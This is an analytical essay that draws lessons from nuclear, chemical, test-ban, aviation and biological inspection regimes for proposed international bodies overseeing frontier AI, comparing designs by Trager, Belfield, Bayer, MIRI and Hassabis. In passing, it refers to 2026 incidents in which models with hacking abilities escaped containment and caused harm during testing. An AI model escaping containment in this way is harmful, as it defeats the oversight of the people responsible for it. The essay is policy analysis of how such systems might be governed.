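Suppose a plant (the numbers are invented) starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,900 kg. It should have 500 kg left, but counts 494 kg, so 6 kg is unaccounted for. The difference may be measurement error, because no weighing or chemical analysis is exact. To detect a real loss of 8 kg 95% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate, inspectors need a combined measurement error with a standard deviation of no more than about 2.4 kg, or 0.12% of the year's receipts. Large plants that handle plutonium as a liquid or powder rarely measure that well, so the IAEA also relies on seals, cameras and more frequent checks. Despite these limits, its inspectors have a physical material to weigh, unlike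 people testing an AI model.

Accounting of this kind cannot find material that a state never declared. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, whose routine inspections found nothing wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider rights, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a complex that routine inspectors had been visiting. The routine inspectors had fulfilled their mandate, which was to check what Iraq had declared.

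INFCIRC/153 lets the IAEA request a special inspection beyond the usual points if a state's information is inadequate. In 1993 the agency requested one in North Korea, at two sites that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency has hardly used the power since.

The Board approved a different remedy, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997. Each state decides whether to accept it, and those that do must also declare their uranium mines, their research on the nuclear fuel cycle and their factories for enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit these and certain other places, usually on 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for particles that reveal past nuclear work.

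The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025. Of these, 144 also had an Additional Protocol, including 138 with comprehensive agreements. Having both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol allows the agency to reach what it calls the broader conclusion, that all of a country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It had drawn that conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), Guinea and Somalia brought both instruments into force in 2026, which raises the number of states with both from 138 to 140.

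These totals make delegation look easier than it was. According to the same IAEA report, 99 of the 191 states have a small quantities protocol, which suspends most safeguards procedures for countries with little or no nuclear material. More than half of the states therefore gave up almost nothing. For 13 of the 99, an outdated version of the protocol gives the agency so little evidence that it no longer draws any conclusion.

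The secretariat has also changed how it uses its existing powers. Its analysts now identify the routes by which a state could obtain weapons material and estimate how long each would take. Inspectors then concentrate on the shorter routes, especially those that would take two years or less. The IAEA insists that this creates no new rights, and it consulted 25 members of the Board about the revised procedure. For almost all states, the expected number of inspections stayed the same or fell. This fits a pattern familiar from principal-agent theory, in which an expert body gains discretion over method while its principals closely monitor its powers and budget.

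Governments decide what happens after a finding. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, the United States joined, and Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against the move and can veto any sanctions there. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, calls the move "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

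Tehran denies any breach and blames the attacks for the loss of access (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). The resolution's four Western sponsors answer that no technical or safety reason now keeps inspectors out and that no state may suspend its safeguards (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). The attacks cannot explain the breach, which the Board found before they began, though they explain much of what followed. The IAEA's only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Inspectors had still not seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

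The agency can still tell governments exactly what it does not know, which is useful. But any government considering admitting inspectors to a sensitive programme will notice that an adverse finding came one day before an attack, even though the timing does not prove that the finding led to the attack.

### Chemical plants and secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, reaches much further into private industry. Members must declare any chemical weapons and weapons factories, and destroy or convert them under inspection. They must also declare civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. The convention sorts these chemicals into schedules by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 includes sarin, a nerve agent with almost no peaceful use, while Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a First World War poison gas that manufacturers now use to make plastics.

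Routine inspections compare a declaration with what is on the site. According to the American Chemical Society, the OPCW carried out over 5,500 inspections in more than 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014. The society describes these inspections as cooperative. By then, OPCW inspectors had visited more than 2,000 of the over 5,000 declared industrial sites. By 2023, they had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents.

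Companies accept these visits partly because of managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the inspection. During the most intrusive inspections, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask that instruments show only whether a listed chemical is present, to avoid revealing a product's recipe. Inspectors may also have to choose a few buildings at random instead of seeing them all. If the host withholds something relevant, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern in another way.

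For suspicions about undeclared sites, the convention offers the challenge inspection, which on paper is one of the strongest inspection rights that states have ever granted:

1. Any member may name a site on another member's territory and ask for an inspection, with no right of refusal for the accused state.
2. The 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop a frivolous or abusive request, and needs a three-quarters majority to do so.
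3. The accused state receives at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land.
4. It must let them inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of landing, but it negotiates what they see under managed access.
5. The inspectors have up to 84 hours on site, unless the host agrees to more.

No member is known to have used this right in almost three decades. The OPCW's news archive records a trial challenge inspection in the United States, completed in the summer of 2001. The OPCW still reports to members on its readiness for a real one, as in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). American officials repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention in its early years, but never asked for an inspection. A clean result would have embarrassed the United States, and the request might have exposed what its intelligence services knew.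 Iran could also have retaliated with a challenge of its own.

The power to request a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have requested such an inspection in April 2018, after a chemical attack in the town of Douma, instead of launching airstrikes.

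Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American strikes. The OPCW supervised the removal and destruction of the 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria declared, but chemical attacks continued. Russia used its Security Council veto to end a joint UN-OPCW team that named perpetrators, so in June 2018 OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to give that task to their own secretariat. Two years later, its investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces were responsible for attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* points out that this was the secretariat's first such accusation against a member. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021.

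More than a decade of inspections, consultations and penalties left part of Syria's chemical weapons programme hidden, and inspectors got much better access only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. According to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, OPCW teams deployed to Syria in March, April and June 2025 and visited nine sites. Chemical weapons experts from the old regime helped to reveal another location, where inspectors later found undeclared items. Some of these might count as chemical weapons, according to the OPCW (2026).

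### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. It will enter into force only when 44 named states, chosen because they had nuclear reactors, have all ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China, India, Pakistan and Russia. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

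The monitoring system works anyway, because the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in November 1996 to build it in advance. The plan was for 321 stations and 16 laboratories, most of which now operate. Seismic stations record shock waves in the ground, underwater stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record very low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. In most cases the host country owns and runs the station under an agreement with the commission.

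The stations send their data to Vienna, where computers combine the signals and analysts review them. The commission then gives signatories a list of events with their time, place and size, together with the raw data, so a government that distrusts the analysts can repeat the work. Governments kept for themselves the judgement of whether a state has tested a weapon, so the commission does not declare that one has. The network detected all six tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017.

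This arrangement intrudes little on states' sovereignty, since signals from an explosion cross borders and nobody needs to enter the test site. But it might miss a very small explosion, or one in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. An on-site inspection could help to settle such a case, but the treaty allows one only after it enters into force, and then only if 30 of 51 council members approve. States have therefore funded the treaty's monitoring for decades without bringing its more intrusive inspections into effect.

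### Auditing the regulator

The audits run by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) come closest to a system in which international staff check governments and governments check companies. The Chicago Convention of 1944, which created ICAO, recognises each state's complete sovereignty over its airspace. ICAO sets standards, but a state that cannot or will not follow one may notify ICAO of the difference. For about fifty years nobody systematically checked whether governments enforced the standards they had accepted.

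The pressure for aviation audits came from one large market, the United States. After an Avianca airliner from Colombia crashed near New York in 1990, the Federal Aviation Administration began to assess whether foreign governments supervised their airlines properly. Airlines from a country that fails cannot open new routes to the United States. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) started voluntary audits in 1996 and made them universal in 1999, which gave governments a common assessment to compare with the American one.

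An ICAO audit covers a state's aviation laws, inspectors, licensing and follow-up of known problems. Auditors send questions in advance, visit on agreed dates and sample the regulator's files. They then calculate what percentage of the requirements the state meets, and the state submits a plan to meet the rest. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft or fine anyone, but if auditors find an immediate danger that the state does not fix quickly, it publishes a "significant safety concern".

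ICAO's audits have force because other governments act on them. The convention obliges states to recognise each other's certificates only if these meet the minimum standards, so a bad audit gives other states grounds to refuse them. ICAO's auditors found serious weaknesses in Thailand's regulator in early 2015. Japan and South Korea soon stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, ICAO published its concern in June, and the FAA downgraded the country's safety rating in December. Thailand created a new regulator and recertified its airlines. ICAO lifted its concern in 2017, but the FAA did not restore the full rating until April 2025.

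This leverage fails when a state has little market access left to lose. In 2022 ICAO published a concern about Russia, whose airlines were flying leased foreign aircraft under double registration after Western sanctions, but the airlines kept flying them within Russia. A good audit result also does not guarantee a safe product. The United States scored well above average, yet the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after their flight-control software activated when it should not have. An international body that certified national AI regulators would have the same problem, because checking a regulator does not check the models it approves.

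### Why biological inspection failed

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with no means of verification beyond a complaint to the Security Council. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositaries, ran a very large secret weapons programme for years afterwards, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. By 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a complete draft of about 200 pages.

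The draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain other facilities. A new organisation would have visited randomly selected declared sites and investigated suspected violations at a member's request. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that further changes would not make it acceptable.

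His government doubted that inspections could detect cheating. A weapons programme can grow its stock from a tiny sample, use the same fermenters as a vaccine plant and clean them before a visit. Biology therefore has no counterpart to the significant quantity, and a clean report might create false confidence. Supporters replied that declarations and visits would make a cover story harder to maintain, and that even a moderate chance of exposure can deter a government, so the protocol did not have to prove a country innocent. As in the earlier example, a moderate chance of exposure deters a government only if its gain from cheating is modest.

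American drug companies feared losing trade secrets. A competitor could learn a lot from the layout of a production line, and a stolen microbe can be more valuable than a document because it copies itself. Supporters of the draft pointed out that chemical companies had already received many hundreds of inspections under managed access. Under the draft, the host would have decided how much to show during routine visits. Several governments had also run practice visits and reported that hosts could protect commercial information.

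The objection that inspections would expose biodefence secrets was harder to answer. An inspector who learns which germs a country is preparing for also learns which ones it has overlooked. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed secret American projects that included a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and a small production plant made from ordinary commercial parts. The US government said the work was defensive, which the convention permits. The story supported critics' suspicion that the government wanted to avoid scrutiny, but also the government's claim that it had something to protect, because outsiders could easily mistake such work for an offensive programme.

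Washington's complaints that the inspections were too weak and too intrusive can both be true, although critics called them inconsistent. A visit might miss a well-hidden violation and still expose an honest host's secrets, and each change that fixes one fault tends to make the other worse. Other governments also had doubts but could leave the refusal to Washington. The convention still has no inspectorate, and its support unit has only a handful of staff.

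### Did mandates grow through spillover or after shocks?

Most of the large extensions of inspection bodies' powers followed a shock. The Additional Protocol followed the discoveries in Iraq, and the OPCW gained the power to name perpetrators after repeated attacks in Syria and the Russian veto. ICAO's audits followed crashes and American pressure, and it added audits of aviation security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The test-ban network's most useful secondary use, sending data to tsunami warning centres, began after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004.

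Haas was still partly right. Checking declared uranium does not work well if nobody looks for undeclared uranium, and he expected spillover from this kind of functional gap. Specialists knew about the gap long before 1991, but governments tolerated it until Iraq made it embarrassing. They then chose a remedy that the IAEA's staff helped to design. The growth of ICAO's safety audits also looks like ordinary spillover. The audits at first covered licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness, and from 2005 they also covered air traffic services, aerodromes and accident investigation, because safety in one area depends on the others.

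Shocks do not always lead to inspections, though. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in the autumn of 2001, months after the biological protocol failed, and the administration did not change its mind. The bombing of Iran reduced inspection. A shock seems to help when it exposes a gap that inspection could plausibly close and that the most powerful states want closed. Even then, change is slow. The Additional Protocol took six years to negotiate after the Gulf War, and 28 years after its approval, 47 states with safeguards agreements had still not brought one into force. If frontier AI follows the same course, a serious accident might start negotiations, but inspections could begin several generations of models later.

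Narrow technical work has survived political conflict surprisingly well when it demanded little from the parties. Russia continued to host monitoring stations after it withdrew its ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty. The OPCW kept inspecting chemical plants while its members fought over Syria. IAEA inspectors kept working in Ukraine during the war and had enough evidence to conclude that declared nuclear material there remained in peaceful use in 2025, although the European Union notes that they could not draw the broader conclusion that all nuclear material in the country did.

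The tasks were hardest to sustain where inspectors needed a hostile government to give them access, as in North Korea and Iran. Hoffmann's distinction between welfare and high politics therefore needs some adjustment. Nuclear testing is high politics, but a state can accept sensors abroad that would record an explosion. States resist much harder when an inspection would reveal something an enemy could use. This evidence best supports the third prediction, since in all four working bodies the international staff report their findings and governments decide how to respond.

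### The cases that did not survive

Four successes and one failure do not show that inspection bodies usually succeed, because rejected proposals are easier to forget than organisations that last. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international ownership and control, but the Soviet Union would not accept it. The IAEA, founded in 1957, was a much weaker body, and a history that begins there leaves out the stronger plan that had already been rejected.

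The usual list of precedents also omits UNSCOM, the UN commission that searched Iraq for chemical, biological and missile programmes after 1991. It had far stronger access rights than the IAEA or OPCW normally have, because the Security Council imposed them on a defeated state, and it found and destroyed many prohibited weapons. Early in 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work as cover to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Iraq had already stopped cooperating, but the reports damaged the commission's claim to neutrality, and the Security Council replaced it later that year. This history is at least as relevant as the IAEA's long record to a state that worries about inspectors in its AI laboratories.

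Membership of the surviving bodies is also selective. States that expect to pass inspections find it easiest to join, and those with the most to hide can stay out. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea has not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. High compliance among members may therefore reflect who joined as much as what the inspectors achieved. But the record also understates the inspectors' effect, since nobody can count the governments that never started a weapons programme because they expected to be caught.

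Frontier AI development is concentrated in a few states, unlike the activities inspected in most of these cases. The IAEA could begin with small programmes and cooperative governments, and add members for decades while the nuclear powers kept their arsenals outside its safeguards. An AI body that began the same way could test its methods and train its staff, but it would miss almost all frontier development. To inspect that development, it would need consent from states that, like the United States in 2001, have advanced industries and defence programmes to protect.

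## How are the proposed AI bodies designed?

Since 2023, researchers and company executives have proposed several ways to get the consent of the states that host frontier AI development, or to work without their consent. In some designs, the international body checks governments, and national regulators oversee companies. Other designs give the international body power over individual training runs. The head of Google DeepMind wants an American body that would eventually test foreign models as a condition of release in the United States, so other states would not have to delegate any authority.

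### The first proposals and what became of them

In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They wanted it to inspect systems and require audits once a project passed some threshold of capability or compute. Belfield turned the IAEA comparison into a detailed design in 2024, and Støre made the same comparison in September 2026. Altman now seems to favour more American leadership. According to the South African news site TechCentral, he called in July 2026 for an international forum led by the United States, and later that month supported the DeepMind plan.

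Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed much stricter limits in two 2023 papers, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews. One proposed a treaty with a compute threshold of 10^21 FLOP, and the other would have let only a single multinational laboratory develop models above 10^24 FLOP. No government has adopted a global cap, but a draft agreement published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation, includes one.

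*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed jurisdictional certification, in which an International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify states' regulation of AI and the states would regulate companies. Nobody has set up an IAIO, but Belfield's design also certifies national regulation, and the DeepMind plan also relies on market access for enforcement.

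Trager and colleagues assumed that states with advanced AI would start licensing developers, or do something close to it, and hold them liable for harm. The EU has since passed its AI Act. But Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until June 2026, said the United States would have no AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. An IAIO founded now would have little US federal regulation to certify.

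### Certifying a country

Jurisdictional certification would work roughly as follows:

1. The leading AI regulators agree on minimum standards for civilian frontier AI with other governments, and help those without a regulator to create one.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and supervises its own developers.
3. The IAIO audits the state. One model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and checks whether authorities enforce their rules as well as whether they have them.
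4. The IAIO certifies the states that pass.
5. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They can also stop exporting specialised chips there.
6. After some lead time, a state must have these trade restrictions in its own law to keep its certificate.

The last step addresses a common weakness of sanctions, that each member would rather leave the cost of punishing to the others. A member that keeps trading with an uncertified state risks losing its own certificate, so members could only avoid enforcing the rules by acting together.

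Suppose a country called Arden sells AI services worth $4 billion a year abroad, 60% of them to IAIO members. (Arden, its figures and the details of its audits are invented.) Meeting the standards would cost it $500 million a year, but staying outside could cost it $2.4 billion in annual sales, so the government passes a licensing law, hires examiners and applies. The auditors read the law, interview the examiners and find that they tested every model before licensing it, so Arden gets its certificate.

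Three years later the auditors return and sample ten licences. They find that examiners approved four of the models before they had finished evaluating them, because the developers were in a hurry and the ministry took their side. Arden's law still meets the standard, but its enforcement does not. The IAIO gives the government six months to re-examine the four models. One of the developers threatens to move abroad, the government hesitates, and the board withdraws the certificate after the deadline passes.

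The IAIO cannot close a developer in Arden or enter its offices, so other members apply pressure by blocking Arden's AI services and refusing to ship it specialised chips. A neighbouring member would rather keep buying from Arden, since changing suppliers will cost it $50 million, but it enforces the ban to keep its own certificate, which protects exports worth $3 billion. After a year without sales to members, Arden re-examines the models and applies again for certification.

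Considering trade alone, Arden gains from certification whenever:

*m* × *V* > *c*

Here *V* is the value of Arden's AI sales abroad, *m* is the share of those sales that goes to members that actually enforce the ban, and *c* is the yearly cost of meeting the standards. With these figures, *m* must exceed 12.5%. If Arden's government also expected a military advantage worth $4 billion a year from unregulated development, even a complete ban would not be enough.

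Real trade would be harder to police. A government can block a chatbot that runs on servers in Arden, but it cannot tell whether an engineer used the chatbot to design an imported pump. Trager and colleagues describe how forestry certifiers trace wood through every owner because certified wood looks like other wood. They add that digital goods can present the same difficulty, though technical marking may help. The ban would probably work for AI services but work poorly for anything made with them.

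A more serious problem is that certification is harder to withdraw from a large state. Members could easily replace Arden as a supplier. If the United States failed its audit, they would have to give up American models and perhaps American chips. Nearly all of them would want to avoid that, so they could easily act together to escape enforcement. The threat of losing certification is therefore most credible against medium-sized states and least credible against the two countries where frontier development is concentrated.

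Trager and colleagues cite 2022 research by Steven Hoffman and colleagues as showing that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to have their intended effects. The research found this benefit in treaties that govern trade and finance themselves, so it is weaker evidence for a safety treaty that uses trade as a penalty. However, ICAO's experience with Thailand suggests that such penalties can work.

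### From an incident registry to a ban on training

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would harmonise and monitor national regulation, promote research and share the benefits of AI. It is less like the IAEA than its nickname, "IAEA for AI", suggests. The agency would grow in stages out of the network of national AI safety institutes. Evaluations would come first, then safeguards negotiated at AI summits, and then monitoring of compliance. The agency would try out audits and inspections of data centres only in the last stage.

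A separate Secure Chips Agreement would penalize states without certified regulation by barring them from importing the most advanced chips. Belfield chose chips because few companies can supply them. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies, whereas each dual-use good (one with civilian and military uses) that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He acknowledges that his designs would be much less compelling if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power or if developers could spread training across many sites.

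The conditional AI safety treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend would reach developers more directly. Once development passed a compute threshold, auditors would examine the developer's models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. That would be a large change for an institute such as Britain's, which tests models under voluntary agreements. How much sovereignty states would give up depends on how the network makes decisions. If only the American institute could pause an American developer, the United States would delegate very little. If other institutes could outvote it, the network would have a power that no inspectorate in nuclear energy, chemicals or aviation has.

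To win consent, Bayer's 2025 *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* limits the proposed organisation to catastrophic risks from frontier AI. It leaves out privacy, bias and market regulation because she sees no prospect of global agreement on them. The organisation's members would include states, companies, researchers and civil society groups. Its emergency units could meet within hours.

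Bayer would enforce the organisation's principles through the application programming interface (API), the connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers. The organisation would keep a registry of APIs for high-risk models, perhaps under a new internet domain ending in ".aiapi", and would remove any API that broke its principles or have its access keys revoked. This would require no inspectors on any country's territory, but Bayer concedes that it cannot catch unregistered APIs or systems that an organisation runs only for itself. It would also have missed the test accidents of 2026, in which models caused harm before any customer had used them.

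Scientists wrote the open letter of 13 October 2026 with those accidents in mind. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them as blaming some of the incidents on "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". They want developers to report every containment failure to an international body, which would eventually publish the reports. Arab 48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) points out that the letter gives nobody legal authority over laboratories and leaves the body's development to consultations with governments and experts. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) therefore overstates what the letter could create when it calls the proposed body a regulator.

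Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. According to CNA, he has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and not existential risks. His argument questions how much the incidents prove, but it is a weak argument against containment standards, which are a remedy for engineering failures.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a stronger body called a "technology stability board". According to BetaKit, it would regulate testing, evaluation and model release, and handle incident reports. He discussed the idea with other G7 ministers in September 2026, before the scientists published their letter.

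MIRI's draft agreement has by far the broadest mandate. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence before people know how to do so safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, monitor smaller runs and track AI chips. Owners would have to keep all but very small groups of chips in monitored facilities. The agreement would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, or 20 times the limit. MIRI's researchers think the agreement would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist.

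Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes starting with an American standards body in his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices brokers under government oversight. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models from any country would have to pass them before deployment in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the risks became serious enough.

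Demis Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Within days, the White House was reportedly reviewing a plan based on FINRA that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. But the White House accord that six companies signed in September contains only voluntary measures, with no formal way to enforce them.

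TechCentral's main objection is that Hassabis does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. The body could keep a Chinese company out of the American market, but some Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters that anyone with enough hardware can use to run the model, and nobody can recall the weights once they are published. The plan would also leave intact the export-control powers that the US government used against Anthropic's models in June, so foreign customers could still lose access to a model that had passed the test.

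| Design | What the body examines | What triggers it | Who belongs and decides | Consequence of a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trager and colleagues** | National laws and how regulators enforce them | A state seeks or holds certification | States, with experts and civil society on the board | Members restrict trade in AI products and chips |
| **Belfield** | National regulation, and later data centres | Training above a compute threshold | Allies first, then other states | The state cannot import advanced chips |
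| **Scholefield and colleagues** | Models, information security and company governance | Training above a compute threshold | A network of national institutes | The network can pause development |
| **Bayer** | APIs for high-risk models | A developer offers such an API | States, companies, researchers and civil society, equally represented | Removal from the registry and loss of access keys |
| **Scientists' letter** | Containment of models with hacking abilities | A containment failure | Left to consultation | Eventual publication |
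| **MIRI draft** | Chips, training runs and research | Any sizeable group of chips | A coalition led by the United States and China | The training or research must stop |
| **Hassabis** | Models before release | Scores on a set of benchmarks | An American board with independent experts | None at first; later, no deployment in the United States |

### States or companies

Certifying states rather than companies keeps foreign inspectors away from developers' secrets, because officials who already work under national secrecy law would deal with the companies. Trager and colleagues give this as a main advantage over an AI version of the IAEA. Some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets, and Trager and colleagues warn that states with weaker AI industries could try the same. National regulators can also act faster when a developer breaks the rules.

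However, a regulator may want its country's developers to succeed. A well-rated regulator certified the Boeing 737 MAX despite its faults, and commercial rivalry between states would give AI regulators further reasons to overlook faults. Auditors could reduce the problem by repeating a sample of the regulator's model tests, but they would then need access to models, and certifying states was meant to avoid that.

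Inspecting companies gives more direct evidence than certifying states. Belfield expects international governance to concentrate on 5 to 10 companies, whereas a universal certification system would cover more than 190 states, most of which have no frontier developer to regulate. But a state can still refuse to let inspectors in, so it would have to consent to inspections instead of certification.

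Trager and colleagues would also let the IAIO monitor companies directly for states that ask it to. This would help small countries that cannot afford a regulator, but the states with the most important developers are the least likely to ask.

### Where to set the trigger

Proposed compute thresholds vary widely. Scholefield and colleagues list figures from 10^21 FLOP (Miotti and Wasil) through 10^24 (Trager and colleagues) to 10^25 (the campaign group PauseAI). The EU's AI Act also uses 10^25, while President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used 10^26. By Belfield's figures for past models, a threshold of 10^21 would have covered GPT-2, from 2019, and 10^26 would have missed GPT-4.

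The case for a fixed threshold is that everyone can read it before signing. A parliament knows what it is ratifying, a developer knows in advance whether a training run is covered, and officials cannot extend their authority by changing the number. But the number goes out of date and can end up either too high or too low.

Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, while the largest training runs grow fourfold each year. A model that needs 10^25 FLOP to train today would need about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP after two years. By then, the body would have to lower its threshold by a factor of 9 to keep covering models with that capability, or raise it by a factor of 16 to keep covering only the largest runs, a difference of a factor of 144 between the two resulting thresholds.

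The proposals all use compute thresholds but differ on how those thresholds should change. Belfield describes a threshold that rises so that it affects only a few frontier systems. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review focus more on the risk that capable models will fall below the threshold as algorithms improve. A treaty that only describes its threshold as "adjustable" would leave this disagreement for later, when each change would help some developers and hurt others.

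States also have to decide who adjusts the compute threshold. Miotti and Wasil want member states to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, argue for revising it as often as every couple of months, but a diplomatic conference would probably struggle to act that often. A treaty could let the technical staff change the threshold by up to, for example, a factor of three and require a vote for anything larger. It would also need a rule on whether to count the compute that developers use after the main training run to improve or run a model, since researchers disagree about this.

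Hassabis proposes using benchmarks instead of compute to decide which models the rules cover. His standards body would choose the benchmarks and update them regularly. Because benchmarks measure what models can do, the rules would cover an efficient small model but might not cover an inefficient large one. However, a model would be covered only after training, when an accident may already have happened. Choosing the benchmarks would also give the body's staff a great deal of discretion over whom the rules cover.

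Developers might also try to score below the threshold. Hassabis instead expects companies to want the prestige of being a "Frontier Lab". That is plausible while review is voluntary and takes at most a month, but less so once a bad result can keep a model off the American market. Using compute to determine who must give notice and tests to determine what happens next seems better than using either alone.

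### Founders, votes and money

Trager and colleagues recommend negotiating with all UN states while a smaller group considers starting on its own. The smaller group could agree sooner, and its existence would put pressure on the wider talks. Its ability to enforce rules would depend on which states belonged. For an import ban, the founders would have to buy enough for the ban to matter, as Arden's 12.5% shows. A chip embargo would achieve little without the states that control the supply, however many others joined, but even a very small group that included them might be enough.

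Small groups also write rules that suit themselves. The board Hassabis proposes would include people from industry, the US government and the open-source community, with independent experts in the majority. TechCentral objects that no African government would have a say in it, although the body could affect which models reach African markets. A founding group can promise to admit others later, but by then it will have chosen the standards and trained the staff. States that join late would have to accept those choices or lose access.

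Bayer wants the European Union to start the process because, in her view, others distrust the United States and object to China's model of governance. She also considers the EU diplomatically neutral, which is questionable because it regulates American AI companies and has its own industry to promote. MIRI's coalition would include both the United States and China from the start, which solves the problem of coverage but makes the first agreement much harder to reach.

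Voting rules are also difficult to design, because the states whose membership matters most may not join without extra influence. Trager and colleagues list three ways to give powerful states that influence: weighted votes, permanent seats and decisions by consensus. The IAEA's statute, for example, guarantees board seats to the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology.

Suppose an AI board had 12 states, 3 of them with frontier developers, and needed 8 votes to withdraw a certificate. The other nine could decertify a frontier state without any frontier votes, so the leading states would probably stay out. If the rule also required two of the three frontier states to agree, an accused frontier state could block any decision against it with one ally, which would make the leading states nearly immune. A compromise would let a simple majority publish the audit report but keep the stricter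 rule for penalties.

Bayer divides power by subject. States could veto the founding standards but not technical enforcement, and stakeholders could appeal. A government can accept this more easily if it trusts that the mandate will stay narrow. Yet Bayer also suggests that the organisation could later add branches for ethics, human rights or data governance. Supporters may like that, but it gives cautious governments back the reason to refuse that a narrow mandate was meant to remove.

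Hassabis expects most of the money for his standards body to come from industry, because it needs expensive specialists and a lot of compute. Governments pay slowly, and a poorly funded testing body would depend on the developers' own tests. But if five companies each paid a fifth of the budget, a company unhappy with the body could cut its budget by 20% by leaving. FINRA is also funded by its industry, but it is less exposed to this risk than a voluntary AI body would be, because US law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to it. Compulsory fees, collected by governments and set for several years at a time, would protect the AI body's staff better.

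### Facts or verdicts
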